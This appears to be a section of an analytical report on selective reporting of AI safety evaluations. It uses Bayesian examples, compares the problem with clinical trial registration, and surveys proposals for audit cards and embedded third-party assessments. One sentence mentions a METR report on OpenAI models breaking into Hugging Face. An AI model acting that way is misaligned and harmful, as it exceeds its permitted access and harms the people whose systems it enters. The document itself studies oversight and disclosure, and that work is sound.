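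Grünwald and Halpern answer the related charge that the method is too pessimistic by noting that the minimax choice is often the one a Bayesian would make with a maximum-entropy prior. Such a prior spreads probability as widely as the known facts allow, and nobody considers it especially pessimistic. They add that in the Monty Hall puzzle, the minimax choice is also the solution most people recommend. This defence is good in the safeguards example but less convincing in the five-test example, where the worst case is a developer that never announces anything, even though the forecaster has just heard an announcement.

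Van Ommen and colleagues leave open how much worse a forecaster does by preparing for a hostile reporter when the actual reporter is ordinary. In the safeguards example, this depends on how the developer chooses which safeguard to name. If it chooses at random, the minimax forecast is exactly right and there is no extra loss. If it names safeguard 2 whenever it can, a forecaster who knew this would have an average logarithmic loss of 0.46, compared with 0.64 for the minimax forecast.

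### How people and language models handle selected evidence

Putting a prior on the rules is demanding because the forecaster has to treat each disclosure as evidence about the developer's habits too. The earlier experiments on selection neglect suggest that people often miss this step. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024) also found that some receivers partly neglected how senders had selected the evidence they showed.

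*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment in which senders could disclose one or two attributes. When they could disclose two, they disclosed more unfavourable information, because they expected receivers who saw only one to be suspicious about the other. The receivers did not become more suspicious. Readers of a system card may make the same mistake if they see a good score on one benchmark and don't ask why another is missing, though professional forecasters may do better than the laboratory participants did.

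Language models may be better than people at one part of the task, which psychologists call explaining away. When an effect has two possible causes, evidence for one should usually make the other less likely. A developer may announce a pass because its model is safe or because the developer announces nearly every result. In the example with three weighted rules, learning that the developer follows rule B should lower the probability that the model is safe from 0.60 to 0.51.

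People often adjust too little in such cases. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) finds that most language models adjust much more than people do. Overloaded prompts weakened this adjustment in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. But a stronger adjustment isn't necessarily the right size. *Martingale Score* (2025) reviews mixed evidence on whether language models follow Bayes' rule. In one study they followed it after many coin flips, but in another they failed to update correctly about a user's preferences over several rounds of conversation. No published test appears to measure how well language models discount selectively reported evidence.

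No one appears to have used either method on developers' own evaluation reports. *LLAMA LIMA*, which averaged several selection functions, comes closest to the first method. But it reviews researchers' studies of students, and researchers and journals have different reasons for withholding results than developers do.

A forecaster has only indirect evidence about developers for setting realistic weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale and compares models' apparent abilities on benchmarks that developers may have optimised for with their apparent abilities on the rest. The differences were not much larger than those between randomly chosen groups of benchmarks, so there was no statistically significant sign of strategic reporting or of training for the test. This is a reason to give somewhat less weight to rules that would greatly exaggerate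 a model's abilities, though the comparison could have missed a modest amount of selection.

When Lin and Lin deleted three-quarters of their scores, models moved in the ranking by an average of 3.7 places if the deletions were random, and by 5.0 to 6.6 places if high or low scores were much more likely to be kept. The choice of rule could therefore matter, but Lin and Lin did not estimate how likely a real developer is to follow any of these rules.

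## What would have to be disclosed before a report could be taken at face value?

Forecasters have to guess at reporting rules because developers rarely describe them. A developer could remove much of this guesswork by disclosing what it planned to test, what it ran, what it left out and who made those decisions.

| What the reader doesn't know | What would reveal it | What the reader could infer | What could stay hidden |
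|---|---|---|---|
| Which results are missing | A list of tests, dated before the testing | Any gap is a test that the developer dropped or withheld | Tests that were never on the list |
| How a score compares with the unpublished ones | A log of all model variants and runs | How much of the score is luck, without knowing the reporting rule | Runs missing from the log |
| How much luck selection could have added | The number of variants, prompts or runs | Whether a lead is still convincing | How similar the variants were |
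| Whether somebody removed a finding | A mark at each cut, with the reason | That a finding exists, and roughly what it concerns | The finding itself |
| What the developer would have published otherwise | A statement of who chose, when and how | Which results are more likely to be missing | Whether the statement is true |

### What each disclosure is worth

A list of the tests run can change a reader's conclusion even if the developer releases no further results. Suppose a developer reports that its model passed tests 1, 2 and 3. With the pass rates from the opening example, a reader who thinks only three tests were run will put the probability that the model is safe at 0.85. The reader then finds a list showing that five were run. If the developer would have published any pass, the model must have failed the other two, and the probability falls to 0.19.

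The developer has to write the list of planned tests before it has any results, which is hard to guarantee when a benchmark takes an hour to run. A developer could test its model in private and then register only the tests that the model passed. Outsiders could prevent this by writing new questions after the developer registers its plan.

A developer that wants to keep its plan secret for a while could publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the document. When the plan comes out, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the plan hasn't been altered. But the developer could have filed ten plans and released only the most flattering one, so a registry would also need to show how many plans each developer has filed.

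A complete log is the most useful of these disclosures. It would also show how closely the variants' scores are correlated, which Yang and Chen had to estimate from public models. An auditor could check the log against the company's records of computing use, although this check would probably miss a few runs that used little computing power.

The number of variants alone is easier to publish, and sometimes it is enough. In Yang and Chen's audit of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the first-ranked model's lead would still be convincing with up to seven variants tested if every pair had a correlation of at least 0.42. Under that assumption, a credible disclosure that the developer tested six would have been enough. But readers can't infer the reporting rule from the number alone, as rules B and C showed.

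The statement about who chose what to publish is the hardest to check. In the opening example, a developer could raise a trusting reader's probability from 0.51 to 0.95 just by claiming that it would have said nothing after a single failure. A developer that follows rule B has a strong incentive to make the same claim. The claim is more believable if the developer made it before testing, or if its earlier reports include results it would rather have hidden.

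### A known denominator

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. Those figures alone don't show whether the model succeeded on 93% of 400 problems or 0.9% of 40,000. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

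That percentage still depends on how OpenAI chose the problems. For open problems in general, 9% is probably too high if OpenAI left out problems that earlier models had failed to solve, and may be too low if it left out ones they had solved. The figure also combines solutions with partial progress, which is a matter of judgment. "Mostly" means that some problems may have had extra attempts. The denominator doesn't show whether OpenAI held back any results on the other 3,600 or so problems, or whether it would have released anything if the model had made progress on only 40.

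A correct proof is correct however many other attempts failed, and the Xena Project reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. But the total number of attempts matters to someone who wants to predict how the model will do on the next problem, and most safety claims are predictions of this kind. If a developer shows 50 attacks that its safeguard blocked, readers learn little about the next attack unless they know how many others got through.

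### What registration achieved in medicine

To register a trial, medical researchers enter it in a public database before it begins, along with the outcome they will use to judge the treatment. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required registration for publication.

A complete list of trials can show how selectively the results were reported. Drug companies had to register trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if they wanted to use them to win approval. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 of these trials with the medical literature. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and three appeared as the FDA had judged them. A reader of the journals would have thought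 that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when by the FDA's judgment 51% had.

Large trials of heart disease treatments found benefits much less often after public registration began. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on the main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register their trials, only 2 of 25 did. Registration probably explains part of the fall, but other things also changed, including the standard care that patients in the comparison groups received.

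Selective reporting also continued after registration. For *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading journals against their registry entries or protocols and found 58 with discrepancies serious enough to need a correction. On average, researchers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes they had specified, and added 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying so. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters the team sent about the problems.

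Even when the law required sponsors to report clinical trial results, many results went unreported. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) followed 4,209 trials whose results were due on the American registry. Sponsors posted results on time for 41% and had posted them for 64% by the end of the study.

Registration in medicine reduced selective reporting without ending it, and let outsiders measure how much remained. AI has no equivalent of the FDA's list, so nobody can repeat Turner's comparison for safety evaluations.

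### What current proposals would reveal

The audit cards that Staufer and colleagues propose would add details to an evaluation report, such as who the auditors are, how the developer chose and paid them, and what access, time and computing power they had. These details help a reader judge who might have wanted a particular result. They help less in judging what is missing, since an auditor could disclose all of this truthfully and still leave out an unwelcome test. Staufer and colleagues also scored existing reports, which averaged 0.35 out of 2 for access and resources. Four Google DeepMind documents had overall averages from 0.56 to 1.44, so one document may be a poor guide to how a company will report next time.

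*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, an international network of government AI institutes, gives broader advice. It recommends that evaluators state an evaluation's purpose, methods, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest, and decide what to withhold based on whether the audience is the public, a trusted body or the developer. It doesn't ask for the number of runs or tests they tried, although the network's earlier guide recommends preregistration and a record of discarded settings.

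The omission matters because readers can't tell from a margin of error whether a score was chosen as the best of several. In the network's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. If the developer had picked the best of ten equally good variants with independent errors, the score would be about six points too high on average, but the published interval would be the same.

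AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. It requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator disclose conflicts of interest and have a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026), written by the nonprofit evaluator Transluce to meet that requirement, generally allows at most 60 days between telling a developer about a security flaw in a public system and telling everyone else. With a fixed limit, a reader knows roughly how long to wait before treating silence as evidence. But Transluce makes exceptions for binding agreements with developers.

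*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 misses important conflicts of interest. The AEF-1 checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left one or have a job offer. In Bak-Coleman's example, one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the job discussions, but the checklist didn't require it to.

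AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and that Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI's models. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. But an evaluator controlled by a competitor might prefer alarming results, and a reader who assumed the usual preference for reassuring ones would then adjust for bias in the wrong direction.

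AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September with more than 100 signatories, goes further on publication. It calls for companies to allow the release of both findings and evidence, with a time limit on redactions and a short list of permitted reasons for them. If companies followed these terms, a reader could take a redaction as a sign of sensitive material rather than bad news, at least where the two are unrelated.

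### Four ways to publish an embedded assessment

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes four publication options: nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report. It recommends detailed reports at least every three months. The evaluators would control the text and say whether redactions affect their conclusions.

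A summary or detailed report might come with an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings but not the announcement that an assessment took place. Charnock and colleagues point out that this could encourage companies to take part but would keep adverse findings from the public. The compulsory announcement is still worth something. Suppose half of all assessments reach an adverse conclusion, and developers block 80% of the adverse reports and 10% of the favourable ones. If readers know that an assessment took place and see no findings, the probability that the conclusion was adverse is

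(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

Suppose developers can also hide that an assessment took place, and only one in five had one. Readers who hear nothing should then assign a probability of only 0.54 that the conclusion was, or would have been, adverse.

Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who can choose when to commission assessments may do so when they expect good results. A fixed schedule removes that choice, just as fixing the list of tests in advance removes the choice of tests. Developers would still have time to prepare for scheduled assessments, which is one argument for unannounced checks.

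Even a published finding can go out of date. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 179 findings by outside evaluators that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Some companies may have fixed the problem without announcing it, so a reader can't tell which findings still apply. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish plans for acting on recommendations, and then progress reports.

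### When the auditor sees everything and the public doesn't

Giving an auditor full access doesn't help the public if the developer controls what the auditor may publish. Suppose a developer follows rule B and its model passes only one of five tests. An auditor who sees all five results will put the probability of safety at 0.003. If the auditor may publicly confirm only that the announced pass was real, the public's estimate should stay at 0.51, because the developer wasn't lying about the pass.

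A developer's right to veto the whole report does less harm when there is only one auditor with one conclusion to publish. A favourable conclusion is then as strong evidence as it would have been without the veto, because the developer had nothing else to choose from. The veto does more harm if the developer can choose among auditors. Suppose an auditor clears a safe model with probability 0.8 and a hazardous one with probability 0.2. A favourable report from a single auditor raises the probability that the model is safe from 0.5 to 0.8. But if the developer secretly hired four auditors whose errors are independent and released one favourable report, the probability rises only to 0.63, because 59% of hazardous models would get at least one favourable report.

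OpenAI avoided that kind of secrecy by naming its assessors at the start. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) listed Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The company promised them less access than many had expected. AI safety researchers say in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls far short of what the company had promised, and Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

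Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) sets out the terms of its six-week assessment. Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

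The ban on results about internal models can skew what the public sees, even though it applies whatever the results are, because OpenAI also decides which models to release. If it keeps a model internal because the model did badly on alignment tests, the public will see results only for the models that did better. Readers could still take those results at face value for the released models, but not as a guide to what OpenAI runs internally.

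Apollo Research has negotiated terms with OpenAI that make it clearer what a report leaves out. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls such permission to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work "meta-transparency".

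It is less clear whether the public will see what auditors find under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. On 3 December, company leaders and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They are to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Publishing the auditors' findings is not among the four goals.

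### Open evidence and confidentiality

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Cotra's main complaint is that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, so outside investigators should produce new evidence instead of only checking claims. Cotra gives three reasons for making that evidence public. Companies could learn from each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately. Scientists with less to gain from fast progress could help set standards. Outsiders could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

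Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, as Cotra acknowledges, but they wouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgement. Cotra also accepts that disclosure has practical limits. In its report on how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR described its methods but didn't publish its prompts or code.

Confidentiality is most justified for details that could help someone do harm. The international network advises evaluators not to publish weapons-related questions or working methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. Transluce may withhold some of its attacks so that it can later check whether a developer has fixed a flaw.

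Charnock and colleagues add commercial and legal reasons. Evaluators may come across trade secrets, and a court might order the disclosure of documents a company shared with them. Some companies might refuse an assessment if they had to publish everything. Strict publication rules could then move the selection to an earlier stage, where only companies that expect good results agree to an assessment.

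Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A fixed delay wouldn't distort the record for long, but if the developer could extend it for the worst findings, the published record would always look too good.

Most of these reasons concern the content of tests, not their number. A developer could disclose that it ran 40 tests and published 12, without describing the other 28, and have an auditor confirm both numbers. A sudden increase in the number of tests for one danger might suggest that the company has found a problem there, but a total for the whole release would reveal much less.
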